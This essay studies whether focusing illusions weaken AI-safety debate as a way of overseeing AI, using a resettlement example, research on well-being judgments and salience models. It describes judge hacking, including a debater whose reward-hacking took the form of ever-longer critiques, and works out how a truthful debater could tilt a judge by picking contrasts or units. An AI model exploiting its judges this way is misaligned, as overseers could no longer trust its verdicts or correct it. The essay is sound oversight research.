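# Focusing illusions as a weakness of debate and AI-assisted judging

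## Debate, judges and the focusing illusion

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may know far less than either of them, picks the winner. The focusing illusion is an error in which people judging a whole give too much weight to the part they are focusing on. If debate judges make this error, a debater might be able to exploit it.

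Suppose a government has to resettle several hundred families and asks which of two towns would leave them better off. One is on the coast, and the other is inland, with colder winters, more vacant jobs and shorter waits for a doctor. The debater arguing for the coast talks only about the weather, giving accurate figures for each town's average January temperature, hours of sunshine and days with snow on the ground. The judge pictures a family scraping ice off a car, then the same family on a seafront in February, and decides for the coast. The judge may still have picked the worse town, because families who live somewhere spend most of their days thinking about work, money, school and each other, and little about the weather.

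### Judging how well off someone is

The judge here makes a welfare judgment, which is an assessment of how well off someone is or would be under some option. Such judgments have to combine many aspects of a life, and they can be wrong even when the judge is right about each aspect.

Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, defined the focusing illusion in general terms. Someone who judges a whole object or category while attending to only part of it is likely to give that part too much weight. They traced the error to a difference in attention between the person living a life, who attends to whatever the day brings, and the judge imagining that life, who attends to what is special about it. The two can be the same person at different times, so the families could make the same mistake about their own move. Students in both California and the Midwest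 made this error when they guessed how satisfied people like themselves would be in the other region.

Such a judge overlooks, among other things, hedonic adaptation, the return of felt well-being towards its earlier level after a change in circumstances. Schkade and Kahneman cite the finding that lottery winners and paraplegics differ less from other people in life satisfaction than outsiders expect. They suggest that adaptation happens partly through shifts in attention, because people mostly think of other things once a situation stops being new. Adaptation has limits, and people in cold places go on disliking the cold. So the coastal debater could be right that the temperatures differ as claimed and that the families would enjoy the coastal climate more, and the judge could still be wrong about how much better off they would be.

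### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the problem that training AI systems on human approval works only as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Debate is one method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check unaided.

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. In the original proposal the agents choose their answers and may even agree; many later experiments assign them opposing ones.
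3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won. Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge to choose the agent who "said the most useful true thing".
5. The verdict becomes the training reward. One agent's gain is the other's loss, and training makes each agent more likely to do whatever has won before.

The two agents can be copies of one model that learns by playing against itself, as programs such as AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go. After training, the system can skip the debate and give the answer it has learned would win. Whatever judges habitually reward during training therefore also shapes the answers the system gives without a debate.

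Irving and colleagues illustrate the debate game with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument and leaves out everything else that bears on the choice, such as the beaches or the Alaskan summer. They hope that when both players are strong, this single line is good evidence about all the arguments nobody spelled out, because each player would have taken a better line if there were one.

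This example is slightly awkward here because the argument about weather wins the first exchange, and then a fact that would rule Bali out altogether overturns it. The debater for the inland town has no such fact and can only tell the judge that other things matter more.

Irving and colleagues' proposal rests on the claim that, in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If this holds, they hope that both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy. They treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

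They also offer a mathematical analogy for why a weak judge might be enough. Replace the human by a procedure H that does a modest amount of work on a question q and returns yes or no. (In technical terms H runs in polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.) On its own, H settles only easy questions. If one agent may supply supporting material x, the question becomes whether some x exists for which H(q, x) returns yes, and this covers the larger class of problems known as NP. With an opponent who replies with y, it becomes

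∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

that is, whether there is an x for which H returns yes whatever y the opponent picks. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all". When the number of rounds may grow with the question, optimal play covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and note that the theory models judges as limited but free of error. A focusing illusion would break that assumption. The fault would then be in H itself, and stronger play on both sides would lead to whatever the faulty H rewards.

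Their second worry, which resembles the case of the two towns, is that many judgments require adding up different lines of evidence, while a debate explores one. They propose letting one agent summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They write that this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they are unsure whether it works in general. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's plain-language announcement of the proposal, Amodei and Irving said that researchers would also need to test debate on value-laden questions where human biases play a role.

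### Consultants, stand-ins and assistants

Experimenters usually test whether a debate opponent helps the judge by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran both conditions with expert models that could read a story and judges who could not. The consultant often has to defend a wrong answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, dropped that requirement, so their consultancy differs from debate mainly in having no critic. In the resettlement case, a judge in a consultancy would hear about the weather and might not think to ask about jobs, whereas a debate opponent would have a reason to bring them up.

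Human judges' time is expensive, and Irving and colleagues already planned to train models that predict human verdicts. An LLM judge goes further and gives the verdict in place of a person. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model with such a judge on mathematics problems. The model writes a solution as Alice and attacks it as Bob, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether Alice should win. If six of the votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25.

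A person can also judge with the help of an AI that summarises, criticises or highlights material, which is called AI-assisted judging. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested two forms in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. In one, people saw up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, the AI split the task into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. With either kind of help, people corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes than people working alone. An assistant also influences what the judge looks at first, so it could cause a focusing illusion as easily as correct one.

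Judge hacking means winning by exploiting a judge's errors rather than by being right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for AI systems that learn to exploit the prior beliefs, intuitions and biases of their human judges. The error can be as simple as favouring long text. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, before they limited the length of critiques, Bob won on almost every problem by writing longer and longer ones. A debater can do this without planning to deceive, because training reinforces whatever wins, including talk about the weather if that sways the judge.

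### Why errors in human judgment matter here

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI), argue that getting AI systems to behave as people prefer is largely a problem about people. Human judgments enter at every stage. People curate the data, state the preferences that systems learn from, audit the finished systems and oversee them at work. Yet researchers have paid strikingly little attention to how those judgments come about. The paper names five bottlenecks in human supervision:

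- biased and context-sensitive judgment
- plural and contested values
- limited attention and throughput
- limited counterfactual reasoning
- expertise-limited verification

The focusing illusion belongs most clearly to the first, since the verdict changes with what the context brings to mind. It probably also involves limited counterfactual reasoning, because the judge has to imagine ordinary life in a town where the families do not yet live. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a related workshop, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues cite decades of research on such distortions. For example, an irrelevant alternative can change which of two options people prefer, and a number seen beforehand can skew an estimate. They argue that the same distortions bias the feedback used to train current AI systems, and that hardly anyone has applied this research to judgments of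 open-ended text.

Bias is worse than ordinary carelessness because it pushes judgments in the same direction across judges or cases, so averaging does not remove the error. If some judges overrated the weather and others underrated it, a large enough panel would come out about right. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, the part of the institute's research agenda that deals with human supervision, opens with the problem of systematic error and lists limited attention and cognitive biases among the causes.

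Experience may not correct such errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that science has often recovered from poor individual judgments by testing and revising ideas, but that this works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify. Predictions about welfare are also hard to verify. Someone would have to settle the families in one town, wait several years and ask them how they were, and would still not know how they would have fared in the other town.

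### The question

Can a debater win for the worse option using only true statements, by changing how much weight the judge gives to what those statements describe?

A little notation makes this more exact. Let d₁, d₂ and so on stand for how much better the coast is than the inland town in weather, jobs, medical care and the rest, with a negative number where the inland town is better. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the weights that the judge gives to these differences. The judge chooses the coast if

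w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … > 0.

Real welfare judgments may not add up so neatly, but the sum helps distinguish two ways of misleading a judge. A liar gets the judge to believe a false d, while a debater who exploits the focusing illusion leaves every d correct and raises a w. The right weight for an aspect depends on how much it will matter in the families' lives, so changing a weight can improve the judgment. If many of the children have severe asthma, for example, a debater who dwells on the winter air may help the judge. The failure at issue occurs only when a weight ends up wrong by enough to reverse the verdict. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes rating debate designs by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer, and this failure would count against a design on that measure.

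Debate's central assumption concerns lies, so it does not directly protect against focusing illusions, where the opponent has no false sentence to refute. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to penalise statements that the other agent shows to be misleading. That helps if judges can recognise that the talk about weather is misleading while it is still influencing them.

The argument from the weather is three sentences long and the judge understands all of it, so the difficulty isn't length either. Obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are hard to find, are a separate problem. In earlier trials with human debaters, which UK AISI describes as having exposed flaws in debate protocols, dishonest debaters could win with such arguments or with ambiguous language. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, presents a new form of debate designed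 with obfuscation in mind. Belief bias, the tendency to accept arguments for what one already believes, is also a separate problem, because a judge with no prior opinion about either town could still fall for the argument from the weather.

The paper that introduced debate includes a small experiment showing that well-chosen true evidence can persuade a judge of a false claim. Irving and colleagues had two programs argue over which digit a handwritten image showed. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels that the players took turns revealing, and neither player could alter a pixel. The honest player won on 88.9 percent of the images, and the liar won on the rest. When the classifier saw random pixels, its errors were spread more or less evenly across the digits, but the liar's wins clustered on false claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this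 to a rule that players could reveal only pixels that were part of the written stroke, which prevented the honest player from pointing to the empty space where an 8 would have had a line. No published experiment appears to have tested human judges in a similar way, using true statements about people's lives instead of pixels.

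## How attention to one difference distorts judgments of well-being

The weather in the two-town example comes from the best-known experiment on the focusing illusion. Schkade and Kahneman wanted to know how well people can predict how a change of climate would affect the well-being of future generations. Nobody can check such predictions yet, but students already live in both California and the Midwest and can say how satisfied they are.

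### California and the Midwest

Schkade and Kahneman studied 1,993 undergraduates at two Midwestern universities, Michigan and Ohio State, and two California ones, UCLA and UC Irvine. They randomly assigned the students to rate either their own life (the self condition) or the life of a student who shared their values and interests at one of the other universities, in the same region or the other one (the other condition). The students first rated overall satisfaction with life on an 11-point scale from −5 (extremely dissatisfied) to +5 (extremely satisfied). On the next page, they used the same scale to rate satisfaction with 11 aspects of life, such as job prospects and winter weather. Later they rated from 1 to 5 how important each aspect was to the person's well-being.

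Students who rated their own lives were about equally satisfied in the two regions. After adjustment for demographic differences, the gap was 0.01 points in California's favour. The adjustment mattered because the Midwestern samples were 78 percent white, the Californian samples were 44 percent Asian American, and Asian American students reported lower satisfaction than the others. White students' unadjusted averages were also close, at 2.95 in the Midwest and 2.98 in California.

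Students who imagined someone else's life expected that person to be more satisfied in California than in the Midwest. Midwesterners thought a student like themselves would be 0.57 points more satisfied in California than at another Midwestern university, and Californians put the difference at 0.64. The table gives some of the differences in points, with positive numbers favouring California.

| Aspect of life | Students' own ratings | Predicted by Midwesterners | Predicted by Californians |
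|---|---|---|---|
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Winter weather | 4.03 | 4.42 | 3.07 |
| Overall climate | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
| Job prospects | −0.13 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Personal safety | 0.55 | −0.93 | −0.69 |

The students knew roughly how much more Californians like their winters, but they misjudged how much this adds to satisfaction with life as a whole.

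Students wrongly expected Californians to be much more satisfied with their cultural opportunities and less satisfied with their safety. Schkade and Kahneman treat the mistake about culture as another focusing effect. Los Angeles does offer more than Ann Arbor or Columbus, but local people often don't see the sights until a friend visits. Still, part of the predicted gap in overall satisfaction may come from false beliefs about particular aspects of life. A debater who never lies could not introduce such beliefs but could leave them uncorrected.

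Schkade and Kahneman ran a mediation analysis to find out which beliefs could explain the predicted gap. They first predicted overall satisfaction from the region of the imagined student. Region had a strong effect, with an F statistic of 26.6 (a larger F is harder to attribute to chance). Then they added the ratings of one aspect at a time. If adding an aspect removes the effect of region, beliefs about that aspect can account for the gap. F fell to 0.2 with winter weather in the regression, 0.5 with outdoor activities and 0.1 with cultural opportunities. It fell only to 9.9 with job prospects and 15.4 with academic opportunities, both still significant, even though students thought California was better in these respects too.

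This fits the focusing illusion, but it can't show which belief came first. The students rated life overall before they rated its individual aspects, so someone who assumed that people are happier in California might then have rated its winters and culture higher to match. Schkade and Kahneman acknowledge that such a halo effect may have influenced some of the ratings.

The importance ratings measure the weights more directly. Students thinking about the far region rated the importance of climate at 3.28 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.06 for those thinking about their own region. The difference is small but very unlikely to be due to chance, and the importance ratings of other aspects did not fall in response. Both groups rated jobs, studies, money, safety and friends as more important than climate. So a judge may rank priorities sensibly and then reach a verdict that doesn't follow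 from that ranking.

The illusion was modest. Predictions of overall satisfaction had a standard deviation of about two points, so the two predicted gaps were roughly 0.3 standard deviations. They led to the wrong answer because the true gap was almost exactly zero. If the resettled families would really be one point more satisfied inland, an error of 0.6 points in favour of the coast would narrow the gap but not change the verdict.

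Nobody in the experiment moved, either. Some students who hate the cold may have avoided Michigan, so the results may understate how much Midwestern winters would harm families that a government sends there.

### Living with a circumstance and imagining it

In Schkade and Kahneman's account, a person living with a circumstance soon thinks mostly of other things, while someone judging that person's well-being keeps thinking about the circumstance. One reason may be that people tend to evaluate outcomes as changes rather than lasting states. A judge asked what it is like to *be* paraplegic probably imagines *becoming* paraplegic, and so judges the decades that follow by the shock of the first weeks.

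More generally, the judge also finds it hard to give the right weight to the foreground and the background at the same time. Schkade and Kahneman compare this to the fault-tree effect, an error in judging probabilities. People who see a list of reasons why a car might not start give too much probability to the listed reasons and too little to "other causes".

In a survey to test the judge's part, 119 students estimated how often paraplegics are in good and bad moods. Students who had never known a paraplegic put bad moods at 43 percent of the time and good moods at 32 percent. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative put bad moods at 20 percent and good moods at 53 percent. Knowing a paraplegic probably broadens what comes to mind, since a friend also sees the ordinary days. But it also teaches people facts about disability that strangers don't have, and the survey can't separate the effect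 of better information from that of broader attention. The survey also included no paraplegics, so the friends and relatives may have been too optimistic.

Schkade and Kahneman describe a study by Loewenstein and Frederick in which one group predicted how various personal and environmental changes would affect their well-being over the next decade, and another group judged how matching changes had affected theirs over the past decade. The first group expected much larger effects than the second reported.

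None of this work recorded what people were thinking about from hour to hour. The researchers inferred the shift in attention from the pattern of ratings, so the evidence that judges exaggerate is stronger than the evidence for why they do.

### What draws a judge's attention

In the California experiment, Schkade and Kahneman tried to steer students' attention to climate. They told half of the students that the survey was about the effect of climate on well-being, and the other half that it was about the well-being of students across the country. This made no difference to how important students rated climate. Schkade and Kahneman concluded that people do not think of climate when they evaluate their lives, even after a mild prompt. Students did rate climate as more important when they imagined life in the other region, though each rated only one person and no one had told them to compare.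 Presumably they made the comparison with home themselves.

A debater who merely mentions the weather may therefore achieve very little, but a direct question can do more, at least in one famous case. In *Priming and communication*, Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988) asked 360 undergraduates how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had had in the last month. When the happiness question came first, the two answers were almost unrelated. Schkade and Kahneman give the correlation as .12, and a later paper of Kahneman's gives it as −.012. When the dating question came first, the correlation was .66.

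A correlation of .66 means that students with many dates now tended to call themselves happy and students with few tended to call themselves unhappy, as if dating had become the main thing in their lives. It doesn't mean that the question made students happier or unhappier on average.

That result is unusually large. Schimmack and Oishi (2005), in *The Influence of Chronically and Temporarily Accessible Information on Life Satisfaction Judgments*, pooled the experiments on question order and found that its effect is usually small. In the original experiment, the effect disappeared when Strack and colleagues presented the two questions as parts of one conversation. They explained this by the norms of conversation: a speaker who has just asked about dating and then asks about life in general seems to want to hear something new, so people leave dating out. A debate is also a conversation, so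 a judge who thinks the weather has already been dealt with might set it aside in the same way. But a debater who keeps returning to the weather implies that the decision depends on it, so the judge could equally give it more weight.

How far such effects can go depends on how people judge their lives. Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, argue that people have no stable inner sense of their well-being to consult, so they form a judgment on the spot from whatever information is accessible. Some of this information is always accessible, and some is accessible only because of what has just happened. *Life satisfaction and domain satisfaction* (2026), a meta-analysis of 98 samples with 252,647 people, reports that those who are more satisfied than others at one time tend to remain so. We would not expect this if judgments depended mainly on temporary information.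 Schwarz and Strack could reply that people think of the same family, job and health each time, but that would leave less room for a passing remark to change the answer.

This stability applies to people judging their own lives, which they know well. A judge choosing between towns knows little about either and may have hardly any permanently accessible information about them, so one contrast could influence the judgment more. This is an inference, but the California experiment supports it, since students misjudged the distant region even though no one was arguing for it.

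The effect also depends on how many areas of life the questions cover and who answers them. Angelini, Bertoni and Corazzini asked people to rate their satisfaction with several fundamental areas of life before rating life overall. Overall ratings became higher, less scattered and more closely related to the ratings of the separate areas. Drawing attention to many aspects may therefore improve a judgment, which is the idea behind exercises designed to reduce the illusion. In Saeki, Oishi and colleagues' *Life Satisfaction Judgments and Item-Order Effects Across Cultures*, American respondents gave more weight than Japanese respondents to the areas of life that were going best, particularly if they had rated the areas first. Japanese respondents tended to give more weight to the worst areas. The same true facts could thus lead judges from different countries to different verdicts.

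### Income, envy and pity

In *Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?*, Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2006) looked for the same illusion in judgments about money, marriage and work, where more is at stake than with climate. They asked working women what percentage of the previous day they had spent in a bad mood. The women also estimated the percentage for people in contrasting circumstances, and the researchers compared these estimates with the reports of women actually in those circumstances. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more time the group named first spent in a bad mood.

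| Contrast | Actual gap | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Household income below $20,000 or above $100,000 | 12.2 | 32.0 |
| Women over 40 living alone or married | −1.7 | 13.2 |
| Close supervision at work or not | 17.4 | 42.1 |
| No health insurance or excellent benefits | 4.5 | 30.5 |

The women were right that poverty, close supervision and a lack of insurance are associated with worse moods, but they predicted each gap to be at least twice its actual size. Almost all of the error came from overestimating how often the worse-off groups were in a bad mood. They predicted that people with low incomes would be in a bad mood 57.7 percent of the time, but the actual figure was 32.0 percent. For people with high incomes, they predicted 25.7 percent, and the actual figure was 19.8 percent. The actual figures for income come from only 64 women with low incomes and 59 with high ones, so the 12-point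 gap is a rough estimate. But the women exaggerated the gap in all four contrasts.

People may misjudge how income affects well-being partly because they picture the wrong activities. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that someone imagining a higher income thinks of golf or a large television. But in American time-use data, men in families with incomes above $100,000 spent 19.9 percent of their waking time on passive leisure such as television, while men in families below $20,000 spent 34.7 percent. The richer men also worked and commuted more. Women in a separate survey reported less happiness and more tension during work and commuting than during passive leisure, so the extra hours at work could offset some of the benefit of a higher income.

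The 2006 paper reported almost no relation between income and people's happiness over the course of a day, but later research found one. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* describes a large American analysis in which daily emotional well-being rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and no further. It also describes a later study, based on ratings people gave during their daily lives, that found no such ceiling. In 2023 Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers reanalysed the later data in *Income and emotional well-being* and found that happiness levels off only among the least happy people. For most others it keeps rising, and each doubling of income brings a similar gain.

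Income therefore deserves more weight than the 2006 paper implied. This does not undermine the paper's comparison of predicted and actual moods, because the women's predictions and the mood reports came from the same survey. But it does strengthen the case of a judge who thinks the richer town will make people happier, and a debater who dwells on wages may be correcting a judge who gives them too little weight.

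O'Brien and colleagues (2018), in *(Mis)imagining the good life and the bad life*, extended the idea to envy and pity. People have to imagine a whole life before they can envy or pity it, and they may overlook the small annoyances of the lucky and the small pleasures of the unlucky. In the first of five studies, participants evaluated people they knew. The more they envied or pitied someone, the larger the differences they saw between lives. A second study found that the everyday lives of envied and pitied people were similar. In the remaining studies, exercises that brought the ups and downs of ordinary days to mind reduced both emotions.

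Pity was harder to reduce than envy, in that small pleasures improved participants' image of a bad life less than small annoyances spoiled their image of a good one. Kahneman and colleagues' figures show a similar tendency, with the large errors in judgments about people who are badly off. The measures are too different to combine, but together they suggest that people find it harder to correct for a vivid hardship than for a vivid advantage.

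### Other explanations

Some of the gap between how judges rate people's well-being and how those people rate their own may have nothing to do with attention. Research on illness is the best place to examine this, because the gap there is large and well established. In a 1978 study, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at .56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people estimated it at .39.

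Both groups may be right but use the numbers differently. A patient who answers 70 out of 100 may mean "good for someone in my situation", while a healthy person means good by ordinary standards. This is called scale recalibration, and if it explained the whole gap, healthy judges would not be misjudging patients' lives. The same concern applies to California, where students could be enjoying life more but holding it to a higher standard.

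Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008), in *Are They Really That Happy?*, tested whether patients see their own illness as less bad than healthy people do or merely use higher numbers. They asked 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate the quality of life in 25 conditions, which ranged from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down and included lung disease and diabetes. They compared the order of the ratings as well as the numbers. Patients who merely used higher numbers would rate everything on the list higher and leave their own illness at the same rank. Patients who saw their illness as less bad would move it up past other conditions and rate the rest much as healthy people do.

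The results fit the second pattern. Both groups of patients ranked their own illness higher than healthy people did, but neither group rated the other's illness differently from healthy people. Average ratings across the whole list were about the same in all three groups. The difference for lung disease was only just significant in the ratings (p = .04, one-tailed) but clearer in the rankings (p = .003).

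Patients did rate their own lives lower than healthy people did. The average rating out of 100 was 78.5 for people with diabetes and 73.0 for people with lung disease, compared with 82.7 for people with neither. Healthy people had estimated 63.6 for life with diabetes and 54.4 for life with lung disease. Measured against healthy people's rating of their own lives, these estimates imply losses of about 19 and 28 points, while the patients' ratings imply losses of about 4 and 10. The patients were older on average, so these differences are only a guide, but they suggest that the loss is real and that healthy people greatly exaggerate it.

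A ranking test can't rule out that patients rate their own illness in particular too leniently, perhaps as a way of coping. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tried to avoid this problem by asking people about their mood as they felt it. They gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. The computers beeped at random times for a week, and people recorded their mood on a scale from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Patients averaged 0.70 and healthy people 0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 or more but could have missed a smaller one. Only 35 percent of eligible patients agreed to take part, and those who felt worst may have refused. When the healthy participants estimated what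 their own moods would be on dialysis, they underestimated how well patients adapt.

This is good evidence that healthy people misjudge the well-being of dialysis patients, but it doesn't show that focusing is the reason. Riis and colleagues cite two earlier studies that make the focusing illusion less plausible as an explanation for the gap between patients and healthy people. They also found that healthy people underestimate how good their own moods are, which could lead them to underestimate everyone's. *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* separates two main reasons why people overestimate the emotional effect of events. One is focalism, which means concentrating on the event and neglecting everything else in one's life at the time. The other is immune neglect, which means underestimating one's own ability to cope. In a debate, an opponent who reminds the judge of work, friends and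 breakfast addresses only focalism. The judge could keep all of those in mind and still underestimate how well patients cope with dialysis.

People also do not fully adapt to some circumstances, and a judge may be right to give these great weight. In the classic study of accident victims, people with paraplegia adapted to a large extent but remained less happy than other people. Lacey and colleagues cite longitudinal research that found incomplete adaptation after divorce and showed that how much people adapt varies with the circumstance and the person. People with little money, for instance, adapt more slowly to a disability. Losing work may also do lasting harm. *The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction* reports a persistent effect in a study that followed people in East Germany over 20 years.

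Because of these limits, it would be a bad idea to advise judges to discount whatever the debaters emphasise. Schkade and Kahneman note that the illusion is less of a problem when people focus on things that really are important. In the resettlement case, the inland town's advantage is jobs, and a judge who discounted the talk of jobs as heavily as the talk of winter would give jobs too little weight.

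### Which weight is the right one?

To say that a judge gives the weather too much weight is to assume that there is a right weight. One way to define it is to choose a measure of well-being, W, and ask how much W changes when an aspect of life improves by one unit and everything else stays the same. Call the answer for aspect *i* w\**ᵢ*. The judge overweights that aspect if

wᵢ > w\*ᵢ.

w\* depends on W, and the usual measures of W disagree. Life satisfaction is a person's own assessment of life as a whole. Momentary mood is what people feel from hour to hour, which researchers average over a day or a week. Kahneman and colleagues measured both in 745 women in Columbus, Ohio. Household income correlated .32 with life satisfaction, .20 with the women's rougher, overall estimate of how much time they spent in a good mood, and .06 with their happiness averaged over all the episodes of the previous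 day. For being married, the correlations were .21, .15 and .03. In a separate group of 374 workers who reported their feelings roughly every 25 minutes of a workday, personal income was unrelated to happiness, and people with higher family incomes felt more anger and anxiety. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* also reports that income is strongly related to how people evaluate their lives but hardly related to the feelings they experience.

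A judge choosing between two towns might give income a moderate weight. In these data, that weight is too large if well-being is measured by mood, but it may be about right or even too small if well-being is measured by life satisfaction. Whether the debater arguing for the richer town has exploited the judge or informed them therefore depends on the measure.

A life satisfaction rating reflects what people care about, including achievements that don't bring pleasant feelings day to day. But Kahneman and colleagues suspect that the question itself causes a focusing illusion. Someone asked how satisfied they are with life may start comparing their income with other people's, which they rarely do in daily life. If so, the question produces part of the correlation of .32. Ratings of momentary mood depend less on such reflections, but they leave out anything that people value without feeling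 it at the time.

The same problem affects the California experiment, which measured only life satisfaction. Schkade and Kahneman argue that residents don't think about climate when judging how happy they are. Climate may matter little to them, or they may leave it out of their answers even though they are cold and wet for several months of every year. Schkade and Kahneman themselves say that the regional differences go with real differences in what people enjoy and dislike. If the experiment had measured mood, California might have come out slightly ahead, and students would have been right to give its winters some of the extra weight they did. Before anyone could say that the coastal debater had misled the judge in the resettlement case, the judge would need to know whether the government wants families to be satisfied with their lives or to feel well from day to day.

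## How a debater could win by choosing the contrast

Once the government has chosen a measure of well-being, each aspect of life has a right weight. We can then work out how far attention would have to distort the weights before the judge picked the wrong town. Let aᵢ stand for the attention that the judge gives to aspect *i*, where 1 is the amount that leaves the weight correct. The coast's true advantage is

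D\* = w\*₁d₁ + w\*₂d₂ + …

and the advantage that the judge perceives is

D = a₁w\*₁d₁ + a₂w\*₂d₂ + …

A truthful debater can change only the a's. Emphasizing everything equally doesn't help, because raising all the a's by the same factor leaves the sign of D unchanged.

### The two towns in numbers

The figures in this table are fictitious. The coast leads by three points on climate, which has a small weight. The inland town leads by half a point each on jobs and social ties, which have large weights. The towns are equal in everything else.

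| Aspect | Coast's lead | Right weight | True contribution | Contribution with climate at 2.5 times its proper weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Jobs | −0.5 | 0.30 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Social ties | −0.5 | 0.30 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Total | | | −0.15 | 0.075 |

The inland town is truly better, by 0.30 to 0.15, but the coast wins if climate gets more than twice its proper weight relative to the other factors.

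A debater would find it hard to double a weight. In the California study, students thinking about the distant region rated climate only about 7 percent more important than other students did, though ratings from 1 to 5 are a poor guide to the weights people actually use. But the closer the options are, the smaller the increase the debater needs. If the inland town's advantages added up to 0.18, the debater would need to increase the weight on climate by only a fifth.

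The formula also shows that the damage is limited. A debater who can multiply attention to climate by at most k can win for the coast only if the inland town's true lead is smaller than (k − 1) × 0.15. With k at 2.5, the wrong verdict leaves the families less than 0.225 points worse off. A debater who tells only the truth can magnify only a real advantage, and magnifying a small one won't produce a large mistake.

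None of this explains which aspects get the extra attention. Economists and psychologists have proposed several answers, and they disagree about which debater benefits.

### Contrasts that stand out

In salience theory, judges focus on the feature that differs most, in percentage terms, from what they are comparing it with. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013) illustrate this in *Salience Theory of Judicial Decisions* with a shopper who thinks a French wine is 50 percent better than an Australian one. In a shop, the French wine costs $20 and the Australian $10. Because the French wine costs twice as much, the shopper focuses on price and buys the Australian. In a restaurant that adds $40 to each, the prices are $60 and $50. The gap is still $10, but the French wine now costs only 20 percent more, so the shopper focuses on quality and orders it.

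One formula that behaves in this way measures the salience of a value a, when the average across the options is ā, as

σ(a, ā) = |a − ā| / (|a| + |ā|).

The judge then multiplies the weight of the less salient attribute by a number δ between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weights so they still add up to one. When δ is 1, the judge is unbiased. As δ approaches 0, the judge gives almost all the weight to the more salient attribute.

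The model has two attributes, so we can apply it to the towns by combining jobs and social ties into one. Suppose the coast scores 8 for climate and 6 for jobs and ties, while the inland town scores 5 and 6.5. The salience of climate is then about 0.10 for the coast and 0.13 for the inland town, compared with 0.02 for jobs and ties in both. Because climate is more salient, the coast wins if 0.15 is greater than δ × 0.30, that is, if δ is below one half.

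Bordalo and colleagues' account of court awards gives a rough idea of how large δ might be. They discuss an experiment in which Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked federal magistrate judges to set compensation for a man who could no longer walk after a delivery truck hit him. Some judges first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case on the grounds that the damages fell short of the court's $75,000 minimum. Almost all of them rightly rejected it, but they awarded $882,000 on average, while judges who had not seen the motion awarded $1.25 million.

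Bordalo and colleagues suggest that the thought of $75,000 for such an injury makes any realistic award look large. In their model, the payment becomes salient, the judge gives the injury less weight, and the award falls to δ times the loss. If $1.25 million is the judges' undistorted estimate of the loss, δ is about 0.7. The inland town would then still win, by 0.21 to 0.15. The coast could win only if the inland town's true advantages were less than about 1.4 times the coast's. The value of δ is a rough figure from a single experiment, and Guthrie and colleagues instead suggested that the motion made judges consider whether the damages might really be low.

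Bordalo and colleagues expect larger distortions in real courtrooms, where judges are busy and lawyers' rhetoric distracts them from the relevant facts. They may be right, but they argue this without measuring it.

Because salience depends on proportions, a debater could also gain by choosing the units. Suppose January averages 10°C in a coastal town and 2°C in an inland one. If the judge compares the printed numbers, the coastal temperature has a salience of 0.25. In Fahrenheit, the temperatures are 50 and about 36, and the salience drops to 0.08. Bordalo and colleagues measure attributes in dollars, so this example goes beyond their model, but it suggests that a debater should look for a true statistic that is close to zero for one of the towns, such as the number of days with snow on the ground.

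### One large difference against many small ones

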